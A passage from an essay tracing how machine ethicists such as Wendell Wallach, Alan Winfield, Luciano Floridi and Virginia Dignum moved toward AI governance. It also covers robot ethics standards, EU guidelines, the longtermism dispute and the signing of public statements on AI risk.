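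Allen thought Delphi's makers were wrong to rely entirely on bottom-up learning. They had rejected rules because philosophers had argued about them for centuries without success, and they had not considered a hybrid of rules and learning, which Allen had been recommending since 2000. Relying only on learning may well explain Delphi's verdict in the potato example, which a single word seems to have decided. But Allen could not point to a hybrid that did better on such a wide range of questions.

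Delphi is also hard to place in Moor's classification. Formosa and Ryan wrote that an explicit moral agent has an explicit representation of ethical rules, norms or virtues. They also thought that a neural network trained on ethical data could qualify, because it can adapt to new situations. Delphi could respond to almost any new situation, but its makers had not given it an explicit rule against genocide.

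Lifeboat Foundation's *Breaking the Moral Turing Test* describes a 2026 talk by Eyal Aharoni of Georgia State University on a comparative moral Turing test, which compares an AI's moral judgements with those of humans. The AI outperformed the humans on a range of measures, a more encouraging result than the mixed ones Wallach had described in 2024 for GPT-4 and its competitors.

Aharoni's result doesn't show whether a language model is moral or only sounds moral. Comparing answers favors whichever seems more convincing, however the model produced it. Stuart Russell would probably say this doesn't matter as long as the model also behaves well. Vallor would want to know what the model does in an unfamiliar situation when nobody has asked it a moral question.

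Aharoni also studies how far people defer to AI's moral judgements, and his talk covered AI in medical triage. Good answers could make deference more dangerous, because a nurse who has seen twenty sensible recommendations may not check the next one.

One remedy is for models to show how they reached a judgement. In *Crocodile Tears*, an interview published by Harvard's Ash Center, the interviewee wanted models to recognise moral questions they can't truly advise on. When they do answer, the interviewee wanted them to explain the trade-offs and how much weight they give each value, because their users' cultural and religious norms differ. The Andersons' robot already did some of this, since anyone could read its score for each duty. A language model can also describe how it weighed each value, but the description may not match the process that produced the answer.

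Excessive trust was also Wallach's main worry about AI systems in 2024. He told Byford that superintelligence concerned him less than people overestimating how intelligent systems are and therefore putting them in charge of critical decisions. He had been surprised by how much apparent intelligence came from language alone, but the models' stupid mistakes convinced him that they lacked other kinds of reasoning. He accepted that computers could help with complex moral problems as long as they worked alongside "wise human beings". But a company that uses a model to save on staff has a reason to skip the human review he wanted, so a regulator, an insurer or a customer would probably have to insist on it.

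## Did other machine ethicists make the same move?

Few machine ethicists changed direction as Wallach did. Of the eight careers compared below, only Alan Winfield's includes a public change of mind about moral machines. Winfield and Luciano Floridi had worked on governance well before 2015. Virginia Dignum combined governance work with research on software agents, and the Andersons kept building moral machines. Machine ethics was too small a field to fill the AI ethics committees that appeared after 2015, and many of their members came from other fields.

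### Who counts as a machine ethicist

Someone can reasonably be counted as a machine ethicist here if they published on artificial moral agents before 2015 without rejecting the idea. This excludes Joanna Bryson, who wrote about such machines in order to argue against them. Allen, Moor, the Andersons and Arkin clearly qualify. Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, narrowly qualifies because he took up the subject in 2013.

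Floridi, a philosopher of information who spent most of his career at Oxford, counts as a machine ethicist only for his theoretical work. In 2004 he and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders argued that a machine can be a moral agent without free will or mental states, as long as it can interact with its surroundings, act by itself and adapt. People could then hold the machine accountable, for example by correcting it or switching it off, without holding it morally responsible.

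Shannon Vallor and Dignum are borderline cases. Vallor had written mainly about what technology, including care robots, does to human virtues. Dignum, a computer scientist now at Umeå University in Sweden, spent more than twelve years in consultancy and system development before a 2004 doctorate on how agents interact in organisations, according to the World Economic Forum's *Virginia Dignum*. Both later contributed to the debate about moral machines, but a stricter definition of machine ethicist would exclude them.

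| Person | Before 2015 | Main work since | Public and professional bodies | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin Allen | *Moral Machines*, hybrid designs | Philosophy of science and cognition | Hastings Center workshops | Stayed with theory |
| James Moor | Classification of ethical agents | Philosophy of computing | Puerto Rico conference | No visible turn |
| Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson | Medical ethics programs, care robot | GenEth, further work on the robot | Long Beach meeting | Kept building |
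| Ronald Arkin | Ethical control of military robots | Robotics and robot ethics | IEEE initiative, Hastings workshops | Did both |
| Alan Winfield | Principles of robotics, first ethical robot | Standards, accident investigation | British Standards Institution, IEEE | Did both, then turned against ethical robots |
| Shannon Vallor | Virtue ethics of technology | Ethics of data and AI | Hastings workshops, adviser to Google | Mostly ethics of people and institutions |
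| Luciano Floridi | Theory of artificial moral agents | Digital ethics and policy | EU expert group, many advisory boards | Moved, but before 2015 |
| Virginia Dignum | Software agents in organisations | Responsible AI, policy | IEEE, EU, UNESCO and UN groups | Did both |

Some of these labels rest on thin evidence. The participant list in Wallach's Hastings report describes Allen as a professor of the history and philosophy of science at Pittsburgh and Arkin as director of Georgia Tech's mobile robot laboratory. These titles suggest that neither man had left his subject for policy, but it is hard to tell from a title how someone spends their time. Arkin also helped lead the IEEE initiative's committee on affective computing, which deals with machines that recognise or imitate emotion.

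Moor had some of Wallach's concerns long before Wallach did. In 1985 he wrote that computers create "policy vacuums", situations in which people can do new things but have no rules for them. In 2005 he called for better ethics for emerging technologies in general. He then published his classification of ethical robots. Moor seems to have treated governance and machine ethics as two parts of the same subject, so he had no need to move from one to the other.

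### Winfield's path

Winfield, like Wallach, worked on both moral machines and governance, but he started with governance, before he built an ethical robot and later chaired a committee that wrote a standard. In 2010 a British research council brought together a group of experts, including Winfield and Bryson, to write principles of robotics. Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics* explains that the group thought science fiction had taught people to see robots as an independent species, so it wrote principles to govern people. The second principle makes humans, not robots, the responsible agents. Winfield then joined a working group on robot ethics at the British Standards Institution.

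At that time Winfield didn't believe in ethical robots, and he had written in an introductory book on robotics that robots cannot be ethical. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he announced that he had "completely changed" his mind. In a 2025 talk he dated the change to 2014, which is probably when he had a robot to show. He changed his mind because he realised that a robot could use an internal simulator to predict what would happen to the people around it. His first ethical robot used this method to intercept another robot, which stood in for a person, before it reached a pretend hole. Winfield therefore moved from governance into machine ethics in the same year that Wallach and Marchant presented their coordinating committee.

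For a few years he did both. In *How to build an ethical robot* (Hutt, 2016), a piece accompanying a World Economic Forum video, he described his robot as an "ethical zombie" that behaves well because of its programming. He asked whether people who can build even minimally ethical robots are obliged to do so. The first British standard he had worked on came out in April 2016.

He changed his mind again in 2018, after the Bristol experiment in which altering one line of code made a helpful robot harmful. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), he described three risks. A dishonest manufacturer could program robots to exploit its customers, much as Volkswagen had cheated on diesel emissions tests. If a robot's ethics were adjustable, a user or technician could choose bad settings. Worst of all, a hacker could change the ethical rules of a whole fleet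 of driverless cars.

Winfield thought manufacturers could deal with the second risk by making the settings impossible to change. Hacking was harder to prevent, though he granted that hackers can attack ordinary cars too. He argued that an explicitly ethical machine concentrates its behaviour in a few rules, which makes it easier to turn into a weapon. That seems right for a robot like his, where a minus sign was enough to change its behaviour, but less obviously right for a system that has learned its behaviour from many examples and may have no single line to change.

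Two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but now he seriously doubted that anyone should put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even under strong governance. His view had not softened by June 2025, when he gave the talk published as *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025). Still, he had hardly abandoned the field. He gave the talk at a workshop called Machines with Morals and spent much of it explaining how his robots worked.

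### What an ethical standard requires

Winfield writes in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* that the British standard BS 8611 was almost certainly the first explicit ethical standard in robotics. It sets out how designers can assess ethical risk across 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. For each hazard, it includes suggestions for reducing the risk and checking that the measures have worked.

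The designers of a care robot that brings a patient his tablets would have to consider deception, since he might come to believe that the robot cares about him, and privacy, since its records show which doses he refused. They would also have to consider loss of employment, which a normal safety test would never cover. BS 8611 is guidance, though, so a company could consider all 20 hazards, decide to accept them, and sell the robot. The BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) describes a revision meant to help users identify ethical risks better.

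The IEEE's global initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems also began in April 2016. It produced a long discussion document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, and proposed 14 standards on subjects from children's data to facial analysis. Winfield credited the document to more than 1,000 volunteers on 13 committees. Wallach's report gives a similar total for the whole project but says more than 200 of the volunteers contributed to one of the first two versions.

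The initiative included work on machine ethics. One of its committees dealt with how to embed values in autonomous systems, and one proposed standard, P7007, covered the concepts engineers would need for "ethically driven" robots. Someone could join to continue working on moral machines, so membership alone is poor evidence of a turn to governance.

Winfield chaired the working group for P7001, the standard on transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains that transparency means different things to different people, so the standard sets separate requirements for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. For each level, an assessor only has to establish whether the required feature is there, not judge how transparent the machine is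 overall.

These are the requirements for robots, in shortened form, for two of the five groups.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the scene before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation of its behaviour | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
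| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels build on one another. The users' levels don't, so a company can provide a simulation instead of a manual.

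At level 4, the patient could ask the care robot what it would do if he forgot his medicine. It might answer that it would remind him twice and then e-mail his doctor. If he didn't want the doctor involved, he could discuss this with the care home beforehand. If the robot later sent an e-mail that caused serious trouble, an investigator could read why it had sent it. The Andersons' robot would do well at this level because it already scores each option against each duty.

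But P7001 wouldn't establish whether the e-mail was right. A robot that pestered patients all day could reach the standard's highest levels as long as it explained its actions accurately. Even the aggressive robot in the Bristol experiment could pass if its log accurately recorded its attempts to harm the person beside it. Such a log would still be useful, because an inspector would know what to remove. The standard also illustrates how far Winfield's work had moved from machine ethics, since it doesn't require a machine to judge its own conduct, only to make it possible for people to do so.

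The minimum for compliance is very low, because a system only has to reach level 1 for any one group, which a robot can do with a user manual. Winfield and colleagues recognised this, and wrote that calling a system compliant without giving its level for each group would be misleading. They expected designers to use a risk assessment such as BS 8611 to decide which levels a product needs. They set some of the higher levels beyond what robots could do at the time, and left possible long-term advances such as AGI for a later revision.

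They illustrated the method with two imaginary products, a talking teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The cleaner's designers aim for level 3 for investigators, and justify going no higher on the grounds that the machine has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The exercise is good because it makes a company explain what it leaves out, but it can't show whether a real company under commercial pressure would give honest reasons.

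Like most standards, these are voluntary. Winfield expected licensing authorities to make some of them compulsory for safety-critical systems. He expected professional codes to give engineers a reason to press their employers to adopt others, and he also counted on public procurement and ethically aware customers to encourage adoption.

P7001 took more than five years, although supporters of soft law often recommend it as the faster option. The IEEE approved the project in December 2016 and published the finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The EU's AI Act took a little over three years from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force, although the Commission had spent a long time preparing the proposal.

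Machine ethicists contributed to the P7001 standard. Winfield thanked colleagues from a seminar on engineering moral machines, including Michael Fisher, for discussions about transparency. Louise Dennis, who had worked with Fisher and Winfield on checking ethical robots mathematically, co-wrote the article on P7001. Someone must write down a robot's reasons clearly before they can be formally checked or recorded in a log.

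### Floridi, Dignum and European policy

Floridi's policy work also began before the boom in AI ethics. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi*, he co-wrote a code of ethics for the information society for UNESCO in 2009, and in 2012 he became chairman of a European Commission expert group on how digital technology was changing society. He later advised Google on the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove certain results about them. He also served on the World Economic Forum council on technology, values and policy that Wallach co-chaired.

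Floridi's most influential work on AI policy was probably AI4People, a project of the European research institute Atomium that started in February 2018. He chaired its scientific committee, whose members included Dignum and Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM. In *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), the committee compared six existing sets of principles, including the Asilomar principles and those in *Ethically Aligned Design*. It counted 47 principles and found that most fitted under four headings from bioethics: do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, and be just. It added a fifth, "explicability", which requires that people can understand how an AI system works and that somebody is accountable for it.

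The Andersons had drawn on the same tradition for the duties their robot weighs. Floridi and colleagues addressed their principles to the people and organisations responsible for AI and added 20 recommendations for Europe.

Some of these proposals were much stronger than anything Marchant and Wallach wanted their committee to do. They included an EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI products, modelled on the European Medicines Agency, and compulsory liability insurance for certain kinds of AI. An ombudsperson would arrange audits of systems that people thought had treated them unfairly. The woman whose home-care hours fell because of an opaque system could have complained to this ombudsperson. Floridi and colleagues also wanted a European observatory to follow developments, host debates, collect literature and issue guidance, a role close to that of Marchant and Wallach's 2015 coordinating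 committee.

The European Commission was already preparing guidelines. Smuha (2019) explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to write them, along with recommendations on policy and investment. Floridi, Dignum and Rossi were among the group's 52 members. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out on 18 December, about three weeks after the AI4People article, and used the same five principles.

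This is far better evidence of influence than Wallach had for his effect on the United Nations. The two groups are unlikely to have added "explicability" independently, because three people belonged to both, though each group might have borrowed the other four principles from bioethics. But the influence was on soft law. The draft guidelines were not legally binding, and their drafters did not intend them to replace regulation. The group presented the final version in April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

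Floridi's views seem to have changed less than his work. The AI4People article still describes AI as a new form of "smart agency", which fits his 2004 argument. But it calls for accountability to be clearly allocated to humans or organisations, whereas in 2004 he was interested in how a machine itself could be accountable. The two positions are compatible, because someone can correct a faulty machine and also hold its owner accountable. But they lead to different priorities, and a committee advising governments had an obvious reason to focus on the owner.

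Dignum has joined even more official bodies that deal with AI. Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum* lists the IEEE initiative, the EU expert group, the Global Partnership on AI and a UNESCO group for implementing its AI ethics recommendation. TU Wien's *Virginia Dignum* reports that she has since become co-chair of the IEEE initiative and chair of the technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. She also served on the UN's advisory body on AI. She told Olsson (2024), in *Umeå researcher in new UN report on AI*, that the body's final report warned that a few companies and countries controlled AI development.

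Dignum's university website still lists how intelligent agents can reason about moral questions as one of her research directions. That entry may be out of date, but her recent publications support it to some extent. They have appeared in Tech Policy Press, an online policy magazine, and at the main academic conference on autonomous agents. She is therefore the best example of a researcher who took up governance without giving up technical work.

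### Rossi, Bryson and van Wynsberghe

Rossi reached the same committees by another route. She was an established AI researcher and a former president of the field's main international conference organisation when she attended all three Hastings workshops. She became IBM's global leader for AI ethics, a founding board member of the Partnership on AI, and a member of both the IEEE initiative's executive committee and the EU expert group.

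Rossi also proposed and helped organise a conference on AI, ethics and society, where machine ethicists could present their work to AI researchers and lawyers. It first met in New Orleans in 2018, with 62 papers, including the one on the Bristol experiment. Her career also weakens the case that machine ethicists joined ethics committees because they were disappointed with moral machines.

Bryson could work on governance without changing her views. If robots are tools, as she had argued since 2008, then the people who make and own them are responsible for what they do, and it makes sense to write rules for those people. She helped write such rules in 2010, and she later co-chaired the IEEE's affective computing committee with Arkin, who wanted to give robots ethical constraints of their own. In 2023 she co-wrote an article with Dignum and others.

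Aimee van Wynsberghe followed a similar logic. In 2015 she co-founded the Foundation for Responsible Robotics with the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and she too joined the EU expert group. In 2018 she and Scott Robbins published a critique of artificial moral agents in which they argued for codes of conduct and certification, a position consistent with work she was already doing.

The EU group included a philosopher who had argued that machines could be moral agents and another who thought nobody should sell them as moral agents. They could work on the same guidelines without settling whether a machine can be moral, because the guidelines addressed people and companies.

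### Posts, money and changes of mind

Rapidly growing demand for AI ethicists could by itself explain much of this pattern. In December 2017 Winfield informally counted ten sets of principles for robotics and AI, the oldest being Asimov's laws, and found that seven had appeared that year. A later survey that Winfield and colleagues cite covered 84 sets of guidelines. Each new committee needed members, and people who had written about ethics and machines before 2015 were obvious candidates who could join without changing their views.

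Job titles changed too. Winfield became a professor of robot ethics, Dignum became a professor of responsible AI, and Vallor moved to a chair in the ethics of data and AI at Edinburgh in 2020. Few universities would have advertised such posts when *Moral Machines* came out in 2009. Someone who takes one has good reason to emphasise the social effects of AI, and the university will describe their earlier research in the same terms on its website.

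Much of the committee work paid nothing directly. Floridi's Oxford page lists more than twenty advisory roles and describes them as unpaid, and volunteers wrote the IEEE's standards. But over five years Floridi's research funders included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Tencent, as well as public bodies such as the European Commission. Floridi and colleagues also recommended that the EU fund more research combining technology with ethics and law. This was their own kind of work, though they may well have been right that Europe needed more of it.

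None of this shows that companies or funders bought anyone's opinions. A company may prefer to fund research on principles over research that could lead to a ban, without telling the researcher what to say. The AI4People committee asked for compulsory insurance and a regulator, which its chair's corporate funders had little reason to want.

Several machine ethicists were working on governance years before the boom in AI ethics. Floridi was writing codes by 2009, Bryson and Winfield were writing principles in 2010, and Wallach and Marchant had their proposal by 2013. The boom therefore can't explain why they first became interested in governance, but it can explain why they later spent more time on it and became better known for it. Dignum, Rossi and Vallor took on most of their policy roles during the boom, so it is much harder to tell whether they were motivated by conviction or opportunity.

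Winfield's reversal in 2018 is the strongest evidence of a real change of mind. He was chairing a standards committee by then, so he had some interest in promoting standards. But he based his argument on an experiment from his own laboratory, and his conclusion counted against research he was well known for. If he had only wanted a place on committees, he could have kept recommending both ethical robots and standards, as he had two years earlier.

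The Andersons had the same opportunities but kept extending their robot. Their example suggests that machine ethicists could still choose the older project, even if few people joined them. Winfield said in 2025 that machine ethics remained basic research by a very small community, while the study of how people should design and use robots had a large community that was already producing standards and policy. That difference in size is probably due more to newcomers such as Rossi than to machine ethicists who switched fields, because there were never many machine ethicists.

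## Did the shift lead toward AI risk institutions or the policy mainstream?

When Wallach turned to governance, he moved mostly into the AI ethics and policy mainstream, the professional, corporate and intergovernmental bodies that deal with a broad range of AI's social effects. The Future of Life Institute, an AI risk institution, paid for his workshops and gave him a platform for several years. But he never made the danger of superintelligence his top priority, and by 2022 he was publicly criticising the way billionaires fund research on it. Governance work in general is harder to classify, because by 2023 AI risk institutions and the policy mainstream were asking governments for many of the same things.

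### Money, platforms and co-authors

Four things can help show which group someone was closer to: who paid for their work, which organisations gave them posts and platforms, whom they wrote with, and which harms they put first. All of them can mislead. Funders sometimes pay for work they disagree with, and conference organisers invite critics. The harms someone puts first are probably the best guide, except when both groups care about the same harm. Both wanted to stop autonomous weapons, for example, so Wallach's long opposition to them doesn't place him in either group.

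| Test | Until 2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Unclear | Future of Life Institute, for the workshops | Probably the Carnegie Council |
| Posts and platforms | Yale | Yale, Hastings Center, Future of Life Institute, World Economic Forum | Carnegie Council, IEEE, UN agencies |
| Main co-authors | Allen, Smit, Marchant | Marchant, Vallor | Kaspersen, Reuel |
| Harms put first | Machines without moral sensitivity, then new technologies in general | Weak oversight, job losses, weapons | Inequality and concentrated power |

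Wallach came closest to the AI risk institutions between 2015 and 2019, and the main evidence is the workshop grant from the Future of Life Institute. Some of the money supported work on governance. The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation* includes a chapter on agile governance by Wallach and Marchant and another on soft law by Marchant alone. But Wallach and Marchant had presented their plan for a coordinating committee in 2013, a year before the institute existed, so the grant can't have drawn them into governance, though it helped them continue with that plan.

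Wallach also spoke at the institute's January 2017 meeting, in a session on governance and ethics for its grant winners. Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists the other speakers as Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, and Heather Roff Perkins and Peter Asaro, who both worked on autonomous weapons. Only Bostrom was known mainly for writing about superintelligence, so a speaker there could have quite different priorities from the institute's founders.

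Wallach's posts were outside the AI risk institutions. His Carnegie Council profile describes him as emeritus chair of technology and ethics studies at Yale's bioethics centre, a senior adviser to The Hastings Center, a scholar at the Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics, and a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Bostrom helped found that institute, but it deals with human enhancement and many other subjects besides AI. The Carnegie Council interviewed Wallach as early as September 2016. Two years later, he, Russell, Selman, Rossi and Roscoe discussed the workshops' findings there in public, as recorded in Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

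Wallach's choice of co-authors is clearer evidence. Wallach and Russell ran the workshops for three years but wrote separate chapters for the final report. After that, Wallach's most frequent co-author was the diplomat Anja Kaspersen.

### Jobs, inequality and the limits of AI ethics

Many of Wallach's worries in 2019 didn't depend on a major advance in AI. He told the Future of Life Institute that the United States had 1.7 million long-haul truck drivers, and that self-driving trucks might replace them sooner than other drivers because highways are simpler than city streets. If this took ten years, about 14,000 drivers would lose their jobs every month. The economy would have to create that many suitable jobs for them each month, on top of jobs for young people and for workers displaced by automation elsewhere. He didn't think it would, and imagined drivers parking their trucks across the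 interstates in protest.

He suggested taxing a company's profits more if it cut its workforce and less if it hired. The money might help pay for a basic income, which people would receive in return for serving society. An out-of-work actor, for example, could take Shakespeare into schools. He also feared that mass unemployment would hurt poor countries most and undermine the United Nations' development goals.

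By May 2021 inequality had become his main subject. He told the Carnegie Council that when a robot takes over a job, the whole gain in productivity goes to the robot's owners and none to workers. Those owners were already rich, since the top 10 percent of Americans held an estimated 84 percent of the country's financial instruments. Digital markets made inequality worse because they tend to have a single winner, as in search and social media. He thought the pandemic had sped up a long-standing trend.

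His claim that workers get nothing is too strong. If a care robot makes night care cheaper, patients or the county may pay less, and the robot's makers have to hire people too. But he could still be right about the direction of the trend.

On this basis, Wallach called AI ethics and "AI for Good", the effort to apply AI to social problems, well-meaning but "fundamentally weak" compared with the damage the digital economy was doing. A care robot could treat every patient considerately and explain all its decisions, but if it replaced the night nurse, the nurse's wages would still go to a company's shareholders, and no code of conduct for robots would restore them. Wallach still saw some use for AI ethics, saying in the same interview that it could at least set limits on what is acceptable.

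The criticism also applies to much of his own earlier work. Soft law, such as standards and certification, can make a product safer or fairer to its users, but it does very little to redistribute income, which usually requires governments to tax and spend. It is therefore an odd place to start if inequality is the most important harm.

Wallach was just as blunt with officials and companies. In 2024 he told the Carnegie Council about a lunch at a 2023 ITU conference, where one corporate speaker had promised trillions of dollars from AI and another had praised its effect on energy efficiency. He stood up and told the 150 to 200 guests that the trillions meant nothing unless a significant share went to the neediest people, and that AI was becoming one of the world's biggest consumers of energy. He had been invited to speak to such audiences for years, so being part of the mainstream evidently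 didn't stop him from criticizing it.

Wallach also thought American politics was suffering from "corporate capture", since companies could confuse legislators and help pay for their campaigns. This was part of why he hoped open models, which anyone can download and adapt, would democratise AI. He accepted that they would also give bad actors easier access, but he expected large companies to use that danger to argue for keeping control of the technology and its profits. His priorities on this question led him away from the many people at AI risk institutions who put the danger of misuse first and want limits on releasing the most capable models.

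### Wallach's view of AGI

When the Future of Life Institute asked Wallach about governing AGI in 2019, he answered that its timing and form were still "highly speculative". He saw little for governments to do beyond deciding whether to fund some of the research and perhaps watching for the thresholds that would open the way to AGI. He was not very concerned about whether they did the latter, because a robust community outside government was already watching, and he said "perhaps we don't need the government too involved".

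He had an indirect reason to act early. If countries built good mechanisms for governing the AI they already had, they could later use them to slow the adoption of dangerous technologies, or to regulate the approach to AGI once it was close. He admitted this was wishful thinking at the time. In his talks he showed a slide of two robots kneeling over a human corpse, to suggest that people might be inventing their own species out of existence. He wanted audiences to take that possibility seriously without pretending that governments could address it yet.

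The hope is reasonable for some tools. An agency that can already inspect AI companies and make them report accidents would be useful if one of those companies came close to building AGI. The coordinating committee would be less useful, because it might not have time to consider softer remedies before legislation if a company were close to a dangerous breakthrough.

In 2021 Wallach still spoke of a "looming threat" that machines would become smarter than people. Forecasts for this ranged from ten years to a hundred, and he remarked that at his age even a hundred didn't seem long. But he complained about constant hype. He thought AI lacked common sense and any understanding of what words mean, and he doubted that existing methods would supply either. He also objected that nobody could wait for AGI to solve global warming or the unequal distribution of wealth, and he called the hope of uploading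 minds into computers another "elitist dream".

He had personal reasons for distrusting this kind of thinking. He said his family had brought him up to believe that they belonged to a cultural elite, and he had later met the same attitude among people seeking spiritual enlightenment. He now saw it in technologists who claimed that outsiders could never understand their algorithms. They might be sincere, and even right about the algorithms, but he thought it dangerous to depend on technology that only they understood, because nobody could be sure that they also understood its effects on society.

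His 2021 view that nobody should have to trust a digital elite is hard to reconcile with his position in 2019. He was then content to let a community outside government watch for the approach of AGI, and he named OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute among the groups whose work governance could build on. That would leave the same elite to decide when its own work had become dangerous. His later interest in an international body with some power over companies fits the 2021 view better.

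By 2024 his position on research spending resembled that of an AI risk institution. He complained that, despite all the talk, hardly any money was going into AI safety compared with the billions companies were spending to expand large language models. But his reasons were broader. He wanted safety and security research to address a growing list of harms, and he worried less about superintelligence than about misplaced trust in existing systems.

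Wallach was still wary of predictions. He recalled a transhumanist conference 23 years earlier where people expected tiny machines to be repairing cells inside the human body within a decade, and he put predictions of a technological singularity that "devastates us all" in the same category. The failed nanomachine prediction is a good reason to doubt confident dates, especially from the people who made it, but it is weak evidence about AI, which has since improved faster than many sceptics expected. Wallach made these remarks before most of that progress and may have changed his mind.

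### The dispute over longtermism

Wallach criticized AI risk institutions most directly in *Long-termism*, an article with Kaspersen that Carnegie Council published in September 2022. Longtermism is the view that protecting the distant future should be a top moral priority, largely because vastly more people could live then than the 8 billion alive now. The philosopher William MacAskill had just argued for it in a popular book. One of longtermism's main practical recommendations is research on existential risk, including the risk from AI.

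Kaspersen and Wallach began with the difficulty of trade-offs, since money spent on a speculative danger can't also be spent on treating people who are ill today. They imagined governments devoting a quarter of all human resources to asteroid defence, with universities ordered to track asteroids and factories to build missiles. That would be absurd, but spending nothing would also be a mistake, and they saw no obvious way to find the right amount. The same problem applies to engineered pathogens and to AI that is smarter than people but not aligned with human values.

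Kaspersen and Wallach asked readers to imagine a billionaire who has invested in a technology that does some harm now and might wipe out humanity later. He worries that the public will notice the present harm and demand regulation, so he promotes thinkers who focus on extinction, hoping people will believe someone is dealing with the big threat and put up with the smaller ones. Kaspersen and Wallach thought it "no coincidence" that institutes studying the existential risks of AGI got much of their money from the same billionaires who were pursuing advanced AI. They wrote that research on AI that was already profitable and harmful was much harder, if not impossible, to fund.

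They did not mention that Wallach had once benefited from such money. Elon Musk, who helped start OpenAI in 2015, had paid for the grant programme behind the Hastings workshops. Wallach's experience partly supports the argument, since Musk funded research on AI risk while investing in AI. But it also counts against the claim about what donors will support, since the workshops covered much besides superintelligence.

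Another problem with the story of the billionaire is that it implies organisations funded in this way will help companies avoid regulation. Yet six months after the article appeared, the Future of Life Institute published a letter demanding new regulators, audits and liability for harm. A donor who wanted to protect his profits would hardly have welcomed those demands unless he expected them to hurt his competitors more. Kaspersen and Wallach took care to say that MacAskill and others meant well. Their argument is better as a warning about how powerful people could use longtermism than as an explanation of why its supporters believe it.

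A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Carnegie Council misunderstands longtermism*, objected that Kaspersen and Wallach made longtermism seem to require ignoring the present completely. Its author had never heard anyone in effective altruism, the movement from which longtermism grew, argue for disregarding contemporary problems. The objection is fair as a defense of the movement but less fair to the article, in which Kaspersen and Wallach plainly wrote that preventing technology from destroying humanity was a good aim and might well need more money. They wanted to know which other social goods would lose funding as a result, and the complaint about ignoring the present doesn't answer that question.

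Wallach resisted giving priority to dangers that depended on machines nobody had yet built, but he was willing to warn of catastrophe when he thought it was near. In February 2023, according to his Carnegie Council profile, he wrote that humanity risked disaster if governments didn't act on autonomous weapons.

Others in the mainstream took a similar position. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the view of AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group that takes long-term risks seriously but thinks talk of AGI and superintelligence weakens AI governance. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that human-level AI might pose extreme risks but argues that more urgent harms should be dealt with first, because researchers have limited resources. It also cites evidence that AI progress had slowed, though the following year's advances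 made that evidence much less persuasive. The argument from limited resources doesn't depend on slow progress, but it gets weaker as the extreme risks get closer.

### Who signed the public statements

Since 2015, people worried about advanced AI have published statements for others to sign, and the signatures seem to be an easy way to tell which side someone is on. The Future of Life Institute organised four of the five statements below, and the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, organised the one on extinction.

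| Statement | Date | Signatures | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities | January 2015 | Over 8,000 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial |
| Autonomous weapons | July 2015 | 20,171 | A ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| Pause | March 2023 | 31,810 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Extinction risk | May 2023 | Hundreds | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
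| Superintelligence | 2025 | Over 134,000 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support |

It is unclear whether Wallach or Marchant signed any of them. The list of prominent signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* doesn't include them or James Moor, although Wallach and Moor were at the Puerto Rico conference the same month. It does include Russell, Selman and Rossi, who all took part in the workshops. But thousands of other people signed, so we can infer very little from a name's absence from the prominent list.

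That letter would be a poor test anyway, because almost anyone could agree with it. It says that AI systems "must do what we want them to do" and recommends research in fields from economics and law to computer security. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun both signed it, though they can hardly have meant the same thing by it, since LeCun has long dismissed the idea that AI will take over from people.

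The weapons letter made a more definite request, for a ban. The Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people as signatories. Yet Russell told Communications of the ACM that signing committed them only to urging a ban. In theory, he said, someone could consistently argue for a ban while developing AI weapons to defend their country against a larger enemy's attack. Someone could also oppose the weapons and not sign. Wallach supported the campaign against them but doubted that a treaty would work, which gave him a possible reason not to sign.

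Some of the signatures may also not be genuine. The Future of Life Institute (2016) says it marks a signature as verified if its staff have been in direct contact with the person or the person has announced it publicly. It puts all the others through e-mail checks, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. That should catch most fakes, but a name alone on a long list is weaker evidence than a published interview.

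The two latest statements in the table are better tests because they commit people to more. Signers of the extinction statement have to think the danger is real enough to rank beside pandemics and nuclear war. The superintelligence statement goes further and calls for a prohibition, but people could support it because they fear extinction, mass unemployment, or a few companies gaining too much power. Wallach's published views give him the last two reasons at least as much as the first.

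### What the two groups came to share

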